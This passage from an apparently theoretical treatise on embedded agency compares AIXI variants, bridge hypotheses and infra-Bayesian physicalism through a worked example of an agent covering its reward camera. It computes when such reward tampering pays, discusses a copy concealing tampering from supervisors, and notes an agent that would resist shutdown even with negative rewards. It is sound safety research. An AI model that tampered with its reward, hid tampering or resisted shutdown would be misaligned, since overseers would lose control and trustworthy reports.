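AIXI's hypotheses predict percepts and take the agent's actions as given. The agents with delusion boxes and movable blocks could reach more of the reward channel, but their hypotheses did not predict their actions either. An embedded agent's actions are physical events, produced by the same laws as its percepts. Several variants of AIXI therefore predict both percepts and actions, while still receiving one percept per step.

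### One distribution for actions and percepts

Joint AIXI is the most direct of these variants. Wyeth and Hutter studied it because Wyeth could not find a solid formal proof of the common belief that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent. Joint AIXI treats the history as one long string and mixes rules that could have produced the whole string:

$$\xi_U(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t).$$

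Here $w_i$ is the prior weight of rule $\nu_i$, and each rule gives a probability for the next symbol, whether it is an action or a percept.

To evaluate a possible action $a_t$, the agent first works out how probable each rule made that action. It shifts weight toward the rules that expected the action and away from the rest. With the new weights, it averages the rules' predictions for the next percept:

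$$\xi_U(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_i w_i(h_{<t}a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t),\qquad w_i(h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

It then plans as AIXI does, using these predictions.

Because the action appears in the weights, the agent's beliefs about the world depend on which action it is considering. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory, in which an agent evaluates an action by what it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action, rather than only by what the action would cause, as in causal decision theory.

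### Evidence from the decision to test

Suppose $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ has a prior of 0.9 and predicts with probability 0.1 that the agent will hold up the sheet of paper. Suppose $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ has a prior of 0.1 and predicts this with probability 0.5. The numbers are invented. Multiplying them gives the joint probabilities:

| | Agent tests | Agent keeps working | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
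| $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.14 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

If the agent decides to test, its belief in the proximal hypothesis becomes

$$\frac{0.05}{0.14}\approx 0.36,$$

although the camera has not yet seen the paper. If it decides to keep working, its belief falls to $0.05/0.86\approx 0.06$.

In a dualistic model, the belief stays at 0.10 whatever the agent decides. The hypotheses assign no probability to actions, so choosing an action doesn't change their weights. Adding a policy $\pi$ to get the probability of a whole history multiplies both weights by the same factor, $\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})$, which cancels.

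This difference changes how much reward each agent expects from testing. With 10,000 steps left and the same rewards as before, an agent that tests expects a total reward of $5{,}994+3{,}996\,p$, where $p$ is its probability for the proximal hypothesis. A dualistic agent sets $p=0.10$ and expects about 6,394. Joint AIXI uses the belief it would have after deciding to test. That decision multiplies the odds in favour of the proximal hypothesis by five, so joint AIXI expects about 7,421. The test becomes worthwhile for it at a prior of about 0.03%, compared with 0.15% for the dualistic agent.

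Ordinary work also becomes evidence. Suppose the designers control the agent for its first eleven steps and make it work, and neither hypothesis accounts for their control. Each step multiplies the odds in favour of $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ by $0.9/0.5=1.8$, raising them from 9 to 1 to about 5,800 to 1. Deciding to test would then raise the belief in $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ to only 0.09%, and with 10,000 steps left the test would no longer be worth running. A dualistic agent would still have odds of 9 to 1, because the box and the camera have agreed throughout.

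An agent might reasonably learn about a camera from its own decision to test if it is unsure of its own design and machines inclined to test tend to be built with rewards that follow the camera. But an agent that decides by calculating expected reward does the same calculation, from the same history, whichever hypothesis is true. Two hypotheses that both described this calculation correctly would give the test the same probability, and the belief would stay at 0.10. The belief can therefore rise to 0.36 only if at least one hypothesis misdescribes the agent. Joint AIXI cannot fix this by adding an accurate hypothesis about itself, because its policy is harder to compute than any rule in its mixture.

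Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that keeps the joint rules but weights each one only by how well it predicted the percepts. An agent using that mixture would learn nothing about the camera from deciding to test.

### Learning a world that copies the agent

The main results about joint AIXI concern the environment, described earlier, where the reward equals the agent's action. If the proximal hypothesis is true, an agent is in this environment when it always holds one of two cards, marked 0 and 1, in front of the camera.

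AIXI's mixture learns to predict it whatever the agent does. The copying environment has some positive prior weight $c$ and gives every percept probability 1, so the mixture gives the whole sequence of percepts a probability of at least $c$, however long it gets. Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's mixture has no such protection. There is an infinite sequence of actions for which

$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}\xi_U(e_k=a_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)\;\to\;0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty .$$

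The mixture repeatedly fails to predict the correct percept, even though the pattern is easy to see. No program can generate such a sequence of actions, so one can think of an adversary as choosing them.

Some programs in the mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Normalisation divides each by their sum:

$$\hat\xi_U(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{\xi_U(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{x'}\xi_U(x'\mid x_{<t})},$$

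where $x$ stands for the joint string of actions and percepts. After this change, the probability of the correct percept converges to 1 in every deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, as long as the percepts keep coming. This holds even if an adversary picks the actions. The missing probability must therefore have gone to the possibility that the history was about to end, and not to a wrong reward. Whether anything similar holds for environments with chance in them is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely. A camera that occasionally misreads a digit would already fall outside the guarantee.

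These results don't show how joint AIXI would behave if someone ran it. Its own policy would choose the actions, and that policy might never produce any of the bad sequences. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether the agent would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

Most of what lets AIXI choose between the two hypotheses also holds for joint AIXI. Reward is still a labelled part of the percept, so $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ and $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ make different predictions about the same number. The agent can hold up the paper, record the result, and plan differently because of it. It also has definite weights on the hypotheses, but they differ for each action it considers. In the example, its belief in the proximal hypothesis is 0.36 when it evaluates testing and 0.06 when it evaluates working.

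### An agent that predicts itself separately

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agent called Self-AIXI that predicts its own actions without treating them as evidence about the world. It has a mixture $\xi$ of environments and a separate mixture $\zeta$ of policies. It picks the present action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will afterwards act as $\zeta$ predicts, whereas AIXI searches through everything it could do later.

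The method works because the history shows the agent repeatedly choosing the best available action. The policy mixture can learn this pattern and predict that it will continue, so planning one step ahead comes to resemble planning far ahead.

Self-AIXI assumes that its policy and its environment are independent, so the prior weight of a pair is $\omega(\pi)\,w(\nu)$. After a history, the weight is

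$$w(\pi,\nu\mid h_{<t})\;\propto\;\Big[\omega(\pi)\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\Big]\Big[w(\nu)\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)\Big].$$

Actions change only the weights on policies, and percepts change only the weights on environments. Deciding to test therefore leaves the belief in $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ at 0.10.

The decision can still tell the agent something about itself, which matters because a test is worthless to an agent that will ignore the result. Let $s$ be the probability that the agent will leave the paper up if it brings a higher reward, instead of going back to work. The expected total with the test is then

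$$5{,}994+3{,}996\,p\,s,$$

the same formula as for an agent that might forget the test.

Suppose Self-AIXI gives weight 0.9 to a diligent policy, which tests with probability 0.1 and always goes back to work, and weight 0.1 to an opportunistic one, which tests with probability 0.5 and exploits what it finds. Deciding to test raises the weight of the opportunistic policy from 0.10 to 0.36, by the same arithmetic as before. The belief in $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ needed to make the test worthwhile falls from about 1.5% to 0.42%. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) says that one equation in the original paper leaves out the update on the latest action, probably unintentionally.

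Catt and colleagues report a proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, but it depends on assumptions they did not show to hold. One is that the agent's real policy is among those in its own mixture. Another is that the agent's predicted behaviour does not fall much further short of the best possible after an unusual action than after the actions it expects to take. The paper test could easily violate this condition. If the proximal hypothesis is true and the agent predicts that it will go back to work, the predicted behaviour falls short by 0.4 per step from then on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that the condition fails for mixtures that weight hypotheses by simplicity.

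*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) suggests avoiding the assumptions by making Self-AIXI choose at random on a small fraction of steps. If the fraction is 1% and holding up the paper is one of five actions, the agent will do it about 20 times in 10,000 steps even if it never sees a reason to. But if the test requires three particular actions in a row, the probability that the agent takes them all by chance at least once in those 10,000 steps is less than one in 10,000.

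Self-AIXI's reward is also a labelled percept, and its environment mixture can contain the same two hypotheses as AIXI's. A record of the test distinguishes the two, and the mixture's weights determine which one the agent believes. But until its self-model is accurate, Self-AIXI may see no use in a discovery that AIXI would act on, and so may not act on what it believes.

### How can an agent's hypotheses include the agent?

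Joint AIXI's hypotheses cannot describe joint AIXI itself, and Catt and his co-authors had to assume that Self-AIXI's hypotheses could describe it. This is an old difficulty in the theory of computation, where a program that could perfectly predict its own output could also use the prediction to output the opposite, which is a contradiction.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) found a way around this problem in *Reflective Oracles*. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer in general. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can themselves query the same oracle. Each query consists of a program $T$, a history $h$ and a threshold $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability that $T$ outputs a 1 after $h$ is above $p$, and no if it is below $p$. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

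Suppose a program asks an oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, making the answer false. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would then always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. The oracle is allowed to answer at random at that threshold, so there is no contradiction.

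Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) explains that the oracle then assigns 1 a probability between 0.3 and 0.5, dividing the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. This could affect predictions about untried actions. If a hypothesis's program never finishes computing the reward that would follow the paper test, part of its prediction comes from the oracle and not from anything in the hypothesis about cameras.

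Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used these oracles to define a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that such an agent's best policy is computable with the oracle. Its hypotheses therefore include worlds that contain other agents of the same kind. This restores realisability, the condition that the true world is one of those the agent considers. Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to Self-AIXI and, in doing so, fill one of the gaps in the original proof.

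Realisability matters for tampering because the danger of a test depends on who is supervising the agent. Ordinary AIXI has no hypothesis that exactly describes a supervisor who is as capable as itself and predicts whether AIXI will cover the lens. Reflective AIXI has such a hypothesis, so it could take this supervisor into account when estimating the risk of shutdown.

Realisability also makes the agent's predictions converge to the truth, but only along the history that actually occurs, so it does not protect against a dogmatic prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that for any world and any fixed behaviour, there are beliefs that fit everything the agent observes and make that behaviour optimal.

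Reflective AIXI therefore gets much the same results as AIXI on the four tests, with reward still labelled as reward. It can represent the difference between the hypotheses, test it and act on the result, and it has definite weights. It also models the agents in its world, including itself, more accurately than AIXI does. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because a program can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely, although it can never determine how close it is. They add that reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

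### Beliefs about whole universes

Reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI keep beliefs about the world apart from beliefs about the agent. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and his co-authors allow the two to be connected, as in joint AIXI, but with hypotheses that can include the agent. They call a hypothesis about both a universe, written $\lambda$. The agent updates its weights twice per step, once when it acts and once when it sees the result:

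$$w(\lambda\mid h_{<t}a_t)\propto w(\lambda\mid h_{<t})\,\lambda(a_t\mid h_{<t}),\qquad w(\lambda\mid h_{<t}a_te_t)\propto w(\lambda\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\lambda(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

When a universe consists of a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$, they measure the connection between the two by

$$S=\log\frac{w(\pi,\nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

If $S$ is zero for every pair, the agent behaves exactly like one that treats the two sets of beliefs as independent. In the paper example, suppose the only two policies are to test and to work. The pair "test and proximal" has weight 0.05, while independence would give it $0.14\times0.10=0.014$. The ratio is about 3.57, which is also the factor by which deciding to test raised the belief in the proximal hypothesis, from 0.10 to 0.36. For this pair, $S$ is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, about 1.8 bits.

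The best case for such connections is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. An agent that reasons causally will defect, because defecting gets it more whatever the other does. But an agent that knows its opponent will decide as it does can compare the 2 from mutual cooperation with the 1 from mutual defection, and cooperate.

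Reward tampering could have the same structure. Suppose a second copy of the agent watches the camera and can report interference, and a report leads to permanent shutdown. At even odds between the hypotheses, the earlier agent should test if its risk of shutdown is below about 25%. Suppose it puts the chance of a report at 40% overall, but at only 10% given that it decides to test, because a program willing to tamper may also be willing to keep quiet about it. The agent will then test if it uses the 10% figure, but will leave the camera alone if it ignores what its own decision implies about its copy and uses the 40% figure.

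The decision is informative here because the same program runs in two places. A camera has no such similarity to the agent, so an agent that understood itself well would have little reason to connect its decision to test with $\mu_{\text{prox}}$. Meulemans and his co-authors show that a simplicity prior always connects policies and environments to some extent, because a universe whose parts resemble each other has a shorter description. Nobody has worked out whether this connection would favour testing or working in a case like the camera.

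An agent that predicts itself too well may also be unable to predict what would follow a test. If every universe with positive weight gives a test zero probability, the prediction is zero divided by zero. Meulemans and his co-authors therefore require every history to have positive probability, and they note that adding a single universe that behaves at random is enough. That makes the formula well defined but may not help the agent choose. If $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ and $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ both rule out a test, conditioning on one moves all their weight to the random universe, where rewards are noise. To pass the test of different predictions, the agent needs universes in which reward follows the box or the camera and the agent sometimes holds up the paper.

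Unlike AIXI's environments, the universes can describe an agent that lives on but chooses by a different rule. Whether this affects its decisions depends on how it plans. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step, while another action yields 1 once but damages the processor, leaving the agent idle at 0.1 per step. With 10,000 steps left, an agent that searches for the best future policy assumes it will still be able to choose well, and values the damaging action at $1+0.6\times9{,}999\approx6{,}000.4$, slightly more than the 6,000 from honest work. An agent that plans one step ahead and predicts the rest from an accurate self-model values it at $1+0.1\times9{,}999\approx1{,}001$, and refuses. Planning one step ahead takes less computation, and it can also be safer for an agent that might damage itself while securing its reward.

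It is harder to say which hypothesis such an agent acts on. For any agent with beliefs about universes, one can construct an ordinary agent that is certain of a single environment, one that gives the same predictions $\rho(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ as the first agent's mixture. If both plan for the highest expected reward, they can choose the same actions forever, even though only the first is uncertain whether its reward follows the box or the camera. An observer who sees only their actions can tell them apart only if they explore by drawing a hypothesis at random and acting on it. For idealised agents, the weights stored on each hypothesis also show the difference.

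Meulemans and his co-authors also give a version that uses an oracle for the agent's own mixture $\rho$ instead of a reflective oracle. This version leaves out programs that never finish, so no oracle has to fill in predictions for them. But all the agents that use it must share one prior, and each can plan only a limited number of steps ahead before relying on its self-model. In both versions, a universe writes actions and percepts on a single output tape, in a code that marks which bits are reward. A universe may contain a computer whose memory the agent can rewrite, but nothing that happens in it can change which bits on the tape count as reward. The two hypotheses therefore still give different accounts of the same number, even though they now also describe the agent that receives it.

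## What is left of the choice when the world itself computes the agent?

In Meulemans's theory, each universe has a tape on which the reward bits are marked. A real computer has unmarked memory cells that hold voltages, and a program that uses some of them as a reward, so we have to ask what makes a number in the world the agent's reward.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain what changes. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. The game is a function that turns button presses into pixels, and Alexei can hold every possible game in his head, so he is unsure only about which one he is playing. He may press a button just to find out, but the result never changes how he thinks. Since he isn't in the game, he can treat himself as having no parts and never changing.

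Emmy is an embedded agent. She lives inside the world she is trying to improve, so she has no such function to feed her actions into, and her mind is too small to store even one complete and correct description of that world.

Demski and Garrabrant divide Emmy's difficulties into four connected problems: how she decides, how she models a world that includes her, how she makes a more capable successor that keeps her goals, and how she stops her own parts from working against her. Two of her difficulties bear directly on reward. Her models must fit inside the world they describe, and she has no well-defined input and output channels.

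Alexei could hold $\mu_{\text{dist}}$ and $\mu_{\text{prox}}$ as two complete simulations of a laboratory, but Emmy can only hold sketches, such as a rough picture of the building plus the claim that her reward follows the camera. Both sketches are wrong in many details, and theorems that guarantee convergence to the truth usually require one hypothesis to be exactly true. This hardly matters for the sheet of paper, because one sketch predicts 0.6, the other predicts 1, and errors in other details are unlikely to be as large as that gap. It matters more for a plan to guard the signal for a thousand years, because small errors in both sketches could add up to more than the difference between them.

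Emmy's missing channels are a problem even when she knows exactly how the world works, because she has to compare actions but will take only one.

### A proof that covering the lens pays nothing

Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent reasoning about itself by logical proof can go wrong in a less obvious way than dividing zero by zero. Their example is a choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, but it works equally well with the camera.

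Suppose the agent knows its own program and the program of the world, which gives a reward of 0.6 if the agent works and 1 if the agent covers the lens. The agent spends a long time trying to prove statements of the form "if I work, the reward is $x$, and if I cover the lens, the reward is $y$". If it proves one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it works. Otherwise it covers the lens.

One would expect it to cover the lens. But consider the statement $P$: "if I work, the reward is 0.6, and if I cover the lens, the reward is 0." Suppose the agent finds a proof of $P$. It then works and receives 0.6, so the first half of $P$ is true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever comes after it. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true, and the agent can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem then applies:

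$$\Box(\Box P\to P)\to\Box P,$$

where $\Box$ means "it is provable that". Whenever one can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, one can prove the statement. So $P$ is provable, and an agent that searches long enough finds the proof and goes to work.

This agent knows for certain that its reward depends on the camera, but it leaves the camera alone because it has proved that covering the lens would bring no reward. More thinking doesn't change its decision, because the proof contains no mistake. The dogmatic prior had a similar effect but needed a specially built set of beliefs.

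Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because their agent takes the better option only by default. An agent that acted on the first proof of any kind it found might take either option, depending on the order of its search. So the example gives no reason to expect real machines to leave cameras alone. It does show that an embedded agent can have the right hypothesis about its reward and still lack a sound way to work out the consequences of an action.

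### An agent stored in the world

Orseau and Ring avoid the problem by scoring the agent from outside instead of having it reason about itself. They remove the boundary between agent and world in two steps.

In the first step, the agent's code and memory sit in storage that the environment can read and write. At each step the current program $\pi_t$ proposes a successor $\pi'$. The environment takes the proposal and produces the program that will actually run next, $\pi_{t+1}$. If $h$ is the record of programs and proposals so far, and $h'$ is the same record with $\pi'$ and $\pi_{t+1}$ added, the value of the program is

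$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{\pi'}\pi_t(\pi')\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid h\pi')\big[\gamma_t\,u(h')+V(\pi_{t+1},h')\big].$$

Here $\rho$ is the best available model of the world, $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on step $t$.

The formula has no separate actions and percepts. The agent acts by writing to the shared storage and perceives by reading from it. If the storage includes a reward cell, the agent may write a 1 in it and the environment may replace it with 0.6. The cell then holds the agent's output at one moment and its input at the next.

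An agent computed by its world can in principle predict that people will update its code or give it new sensors, which AIXI cannot. But a world can also more easily treat such an agent differently from others. Orseau and Ring point out that for every reinforcement learner there is a world that gives that learner a reward of 0 forever and every other agent a reward of 1. Therefore, no reinforcement learner can do as well in the long run as every other one in all environments.

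### An agent that the world runs

In the first step, an infinitely fast machine outside the world still works out each proposal. In the second step, the environment does this too, and the proposal and the response merge into a single step of the world's own computation:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

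The set $\Pi^l$ contains the initial programs no longer than $l$ bits. After the first step, the program can have as much time and memory as the world provides. This formula takes a single maximum, over initial programs, and then sums over what the world might do, whereas AIXI's formula takes a maximum at every step because the agent keeps choosing.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent starts as a small square of cells. Its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, which they call its heart, survives. Moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid may destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, and to protect its heart the agent may have to learn about its surroundings and dodge these patterns. The agent may drift away from the cells where it began,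 and its edge may blur or disappear. From then on, $\pi_t$ is just a window onto the part of the world that determines the utility, which can be as large as the whole grid.

### Who assigns the utility?

The utility function $u$ is part of the definition of $V$, and Orseau and Ring note that the best program need not represent it at all. Whoever compares the candidate programs assigns the utility. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the processes that determine the initial program, such as its programmers, genuinely choose, though they add that the programmers are also part of the environment.

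In the camera example, suppose the designers decide to score programs by the number in a certain memory cell, and they give probability $p$ to the hypothesis that covering the lens would raise that number. One candidate program spends every step working. Another runs the ten-step paper test, leaves the paper up if the number rises, and goes back to work if it doesn't. With 10,000 steps and the same rewards as before, the designers should prefer the second program when $p$ is above about 0.15%. A Bayesian agent would use the same threshold to decide whether to run the test, but here the designers do the calculation. The program they choose might be only a few lines long and contain no probabilities or hypotheses about cameras.

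The formula separates two questions that the dualistic model had combined: which number counts, and how that number behaves when someone covers the lens. The designers settle the first when they choose $u$, and only evidence can settle the second. If the designers instead scored programs by the number on the box, a program that left the lens alone could score higher under the same $\rho$, and no experiment the program ran could show that they had picked the wrong number.

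So the designers make only part of the choice between the hypotheses. They weigh the probabilities in advance, but the program's later actions depend on what it observes. If the designers expect it to encounter many unfamiliar reward channels, a separate instruction for each would take too many bits. The best short program would then probably contain a general method for forming and testing hypotheses, and something like the original choice would take place inside it, although the formula doesn't guarantee this.

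Wyeth and Hutter think this most extreme model captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. The camera example supports their doubt, since the memory cell, the lens, the two programs and the value of $p$ all had to come from outside the formula. By itself, the formula doesn't imply that an agent will have a memory, test anything, or survive its first step.

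Orseau and Ring partly concede this, saying that we greatly lack insight into $\rho$ and that, for narrow AI, the framework might count as a step backward because it hides the interaction between agent and world. But the framework lets one ask which part of the world's computation is the agent, and what it would mean for the agent to die, where earlier theories took the answers for granted. On the question of reward, though, Wyeth and Hutter's complaint seems right. To predict what the agent will conclude about its reward, a theory needs some assumption linking the physical world to the data the agent learns from.

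### What is a bridge hypothesis?

Nate Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015) describes an embedded agent's learning problem as using sensory data to infer a universe that contains and computes the agent. Researchers call this naturalised induction. Under the leading theories of induction, a reasoner can't treat its own computations as processes in the world.

Rob Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* introduces the missing link with an imaginary agent called Cai, which experiences a sequence of colours, each cyan, magenta or yellow, and has to predict the next ones. Cai supposes that it is the central tile in a grid of nine tiles, each black, white or grey, and that the colours it experiences come from the four tiles next to it.

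Two theories fit everything Cai has experienced. In the first, black tiles always look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta, and the tiles change according to complicated laws. In the second, the tiles follow one simple law, neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but a grey tile to the north looks cyan instead of magenta. The theories differ on what the grid looks like now and which colours will come next.

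The part of each theory that links tiles to colours is a bridge hypothesis. In general, a bridge hypothesis is a claim about which physical events are the agent's own percepts and actions, and the agent can revise it in the light of evidence. One simple way to weigh such claims is to give a weight to each pair of a physical theory $\varphi$ and a bridge $\beta$:

$$w(\varphi,\beta\mid d)\;\propto\;2^{-K(\varphi)-K(\beta)}\,P(d\mid\varphi,\beta),$$

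where $d$ is the agent's data. The formula makes complicated bridges costly, and Bensinger explains why they should be. With a complicated enough bridge, an agent could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with each atom separately connected to some experience. But if bridges have to be extremely simple, the agent will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own experiences.

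Bensinger objects to building in a bridge that the agent can never revise, because designers aren't certain which bridge is correct and the agent's hardware may change. If an engineer moved the reward to a different memory cell, for example, an agent with a fixed bridge might go on guarding the old cell.

Bensinger's follow-up, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), argues that even a physical agent that fully understood itself would probably still need a bridge. Learning requires one process that supplies new information and another that the information changes. The agent has to keep track of which is which, even if it knows that both are patterns in the same transistors. The only possible exception he knows of is updateless decision theory, which has no updatable hypotheses, and he says he doesn't understand it well enough to judge.

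AIXI already has bridges, because any of its hypotheses that simulates a physical world must also include a rule for reading the agent's percepts off that world. This rule lets AIXI consider that its reward comes from a keyboard in Oxford. But the rule's output is a percept by definition, and it goes to an agent outside the simulation. AIXI can believe that a computer in the simulated building receives the same numbers it does, but not that this computer performs AIXI's computation.

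### "This register is my reward"

In a dualistic model, hypotheses can place the source of reward closer and closer to the agent until the last one, that reward equals the number at the agent's input, is true by definition. A physical agent's input is a particular object, such as a memory cell, so "The number in cell 12 is my reward" is a claim about the world and could be false. For instance, cell 12 may hold a spare copy of the reward while the program that chooses actions reads cell 13. The agent could find this out by writing a 1 in cell 12 and leaving the 0.6 in cell 13. If it then registered a reward of 0.6, it would know it had been wrong about cell 12.

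So the distal and proximal hypotheses both become bridge hypotheses, the proximal one even at the input itself. The agent can be sure of all the physics (the box, the paper, the lens, the wire and the cells) and still be unsure which of these physical numbers is its reward. The only thing still true by definition is that the reward it registers is the reward it registers, and the agent can't use that to work out what to protect.

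This makes the sheet of paper a test of the physics and the bridge together:

| What the paper changes | What the agent's reward is | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the camera sees | The number on the box | 0.6 |
| Only what the camera sees | The number the camera sees | 1 |
| What the camera sees and the number on the box | The number on the box | 1 |

A reward of 1 rules out the first combination but not the third, in which the paper has somehow changed the box as well. In the discussion below his post *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) similarly suggests that a dualistic agent might tamper with its camera because it believes this gives it a godlike power to edit the world.

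A simplicity prior helps rule this out. If it takes twenty extra bits to describe a world in which paper in front of a lens changes a distant display, the third combination starts with about a millionth of the second's weight. A second camera aimed at the box would give the agent more evidence, though the agent would also need a bridge linking that camera's picture to its own observations. An agent that believed the third combination would leave the paper up like any other tamperer, but it would think it was making the world better.

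### Physics without a privileged percept

In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which the agent needs no separate bridge hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter mention it as one of the more extreme departures from AIXI's framework.

A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the belief is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and that the agent judges each policy by the worst case in the set. Kosoy gives two reasons for this approach: an agent smaller than its universe cannot describe it exactly, and an agent needs real uncertainty about its own future behaviour to consider alternatives.

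From such a hypothesis, the theory works out which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe is running a program if a different output from that program would have led to a different physical state. Take the agent's own code, applied to a history that ends with a reward of 1, and suppose that its output is either "leave the paper up" or "take it down". With invented numbers, say that the paper will be up a minute later with probability 0.9 if the output is the first, and with probability 0.2 if it is the second. The highest probability the theory allows for the universe *not* running the code on that history is then

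$$1-|0.9-0.2|=0.3.$$

This number would be 1 if the program's output were unrelated to the paper's position and to everything else in the physical state.

The theory defines the agent's experience in the same terms. The agent has received a reward of 1 if the universe runs the agent's code on a history that ends in a 1. No memory cell has special status. A 1 in cell 12 matters only if it causes the universe to run the code on such a history, and the definition still applies if an engineer moves the reward to cell 13.

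The camera hypothesis is then that when the camera sees a 1, the universe runs the agent's code on a history ending in a 1. The agent can test this with a sheet of paper, as before. Kosoy and Appel show that, under certain conditions, their theory gives the same values as the ordinary calculation when there is a clean boundary between agent and environment. The camera example should therefore give the same result as long as nobody interferes with the computer.

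The theory does change which hypotheses are simple. In a dualistic model, "once the picture goes black, everything will be different" is a short hypothesis, because a black picture is a simple percept. In a physicalist model, the same hypothesis needs an exception to the laws of physics for a towel over one particular camera, which takes much longer to describe. A physicalist agent should therefore be less prone to baseless fears of covering the lens. The hypothesis that a supervisor punishes tampering needs no such exception, so the agent would still take that danger seriously.

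### The more the universe computes, the better

The theory can establish that the universe is running a program, but it can never establish that it isn't, because a closer look at the physics might reveal the program running somewhere. The agent's preferences have to respect this. If $L$ is the agent's loss, which it tries to keep low, then $L$ can never go up because the universe runs more programs. This is the monotonicity principle. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, and could have a life with low reward, a life with high reward, both (in two copies) or neither, it requires

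$$L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{low})\ge L(\text{both}),\qquad L(\text{neither})\ge L(\text{high})\ge L(\text{both}).$$

Nothing can be worse for such an agent than never running at all, and an extra copy of itself can never make things worse.

This restriction is strange for an agent that seeks reward. Suppose an agent will receive a reward of −0.5 at each of its 10,000 remaining steps. An ordinary reinforcement learner that expects zero reward after shutdown would compare −5,000 with 0 and prefer to be switched off. A selfish physicalist agent cannot have that preference, because it treats being switched off as if the worst possible continuation had followed. The agents in Cohen's argument resist shutdown because they would lose a high reward, but this one would resist even if all its future rewards were negative.

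In Kosoy and Appel's definition for selfish agents, the best-off copy determines the loss, which seems to open another route to tampering. If an agent uses a computer to run its own code on an invented history in which every reward is 1, the universe has run that code on that history, so the agent counts as having experienced it. One such simulation would lower the loss as much as seizing the real camera would, without falsifying any register. Kosoy and Appel say that an agent that simulates itself should expect to experience the simulation.

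Kosoy regards the monotonicity principle as the strongest objection to the theory, because people can easily imagine worlds worse than nothing. She and Appel consider several responses. People may not be perfect physicalists, or something may be wrong with the formalism. An agent may never be certain that death is the end, in which case it would rank death a little above the worst outcome. One could also accept the principle. Kosoy later added that there seem to be ways to avoid it.

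### Which tests survive?

How well the choice holds up on the four tests depends on which theory replaces the boundary:

| Test | Space-time embedding | Bridge hypotheses | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hypotheses differ in prediction | Once the designers choose a number to score | Yes | Yes |
| The agent can tell them apart | If its program keeps a record | As long as the recording process survives | As long as the recording process survives |
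| They lead to different actions | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not, if a selfish agent can simulate itself |
| There is a fact about which one the agent acts on | If we can say which part of the world is the agent | Not always, if there are copies | Unsettled |

The second test fails for some claims about the agent's own future. Bensinger notes in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* that a complete bridge hypothesis must include when the agent has no data. Suppose the agent's computer is wearing out, and the agent could move its program and memories to a new one that always supplies a reward of 1. Moving would end its rewards forever under a bridge hypothesis where its reward is the number in a cell of the old computer, but would bring a 1 at every step if its reward is instead the number read by whatever machine runs its program.

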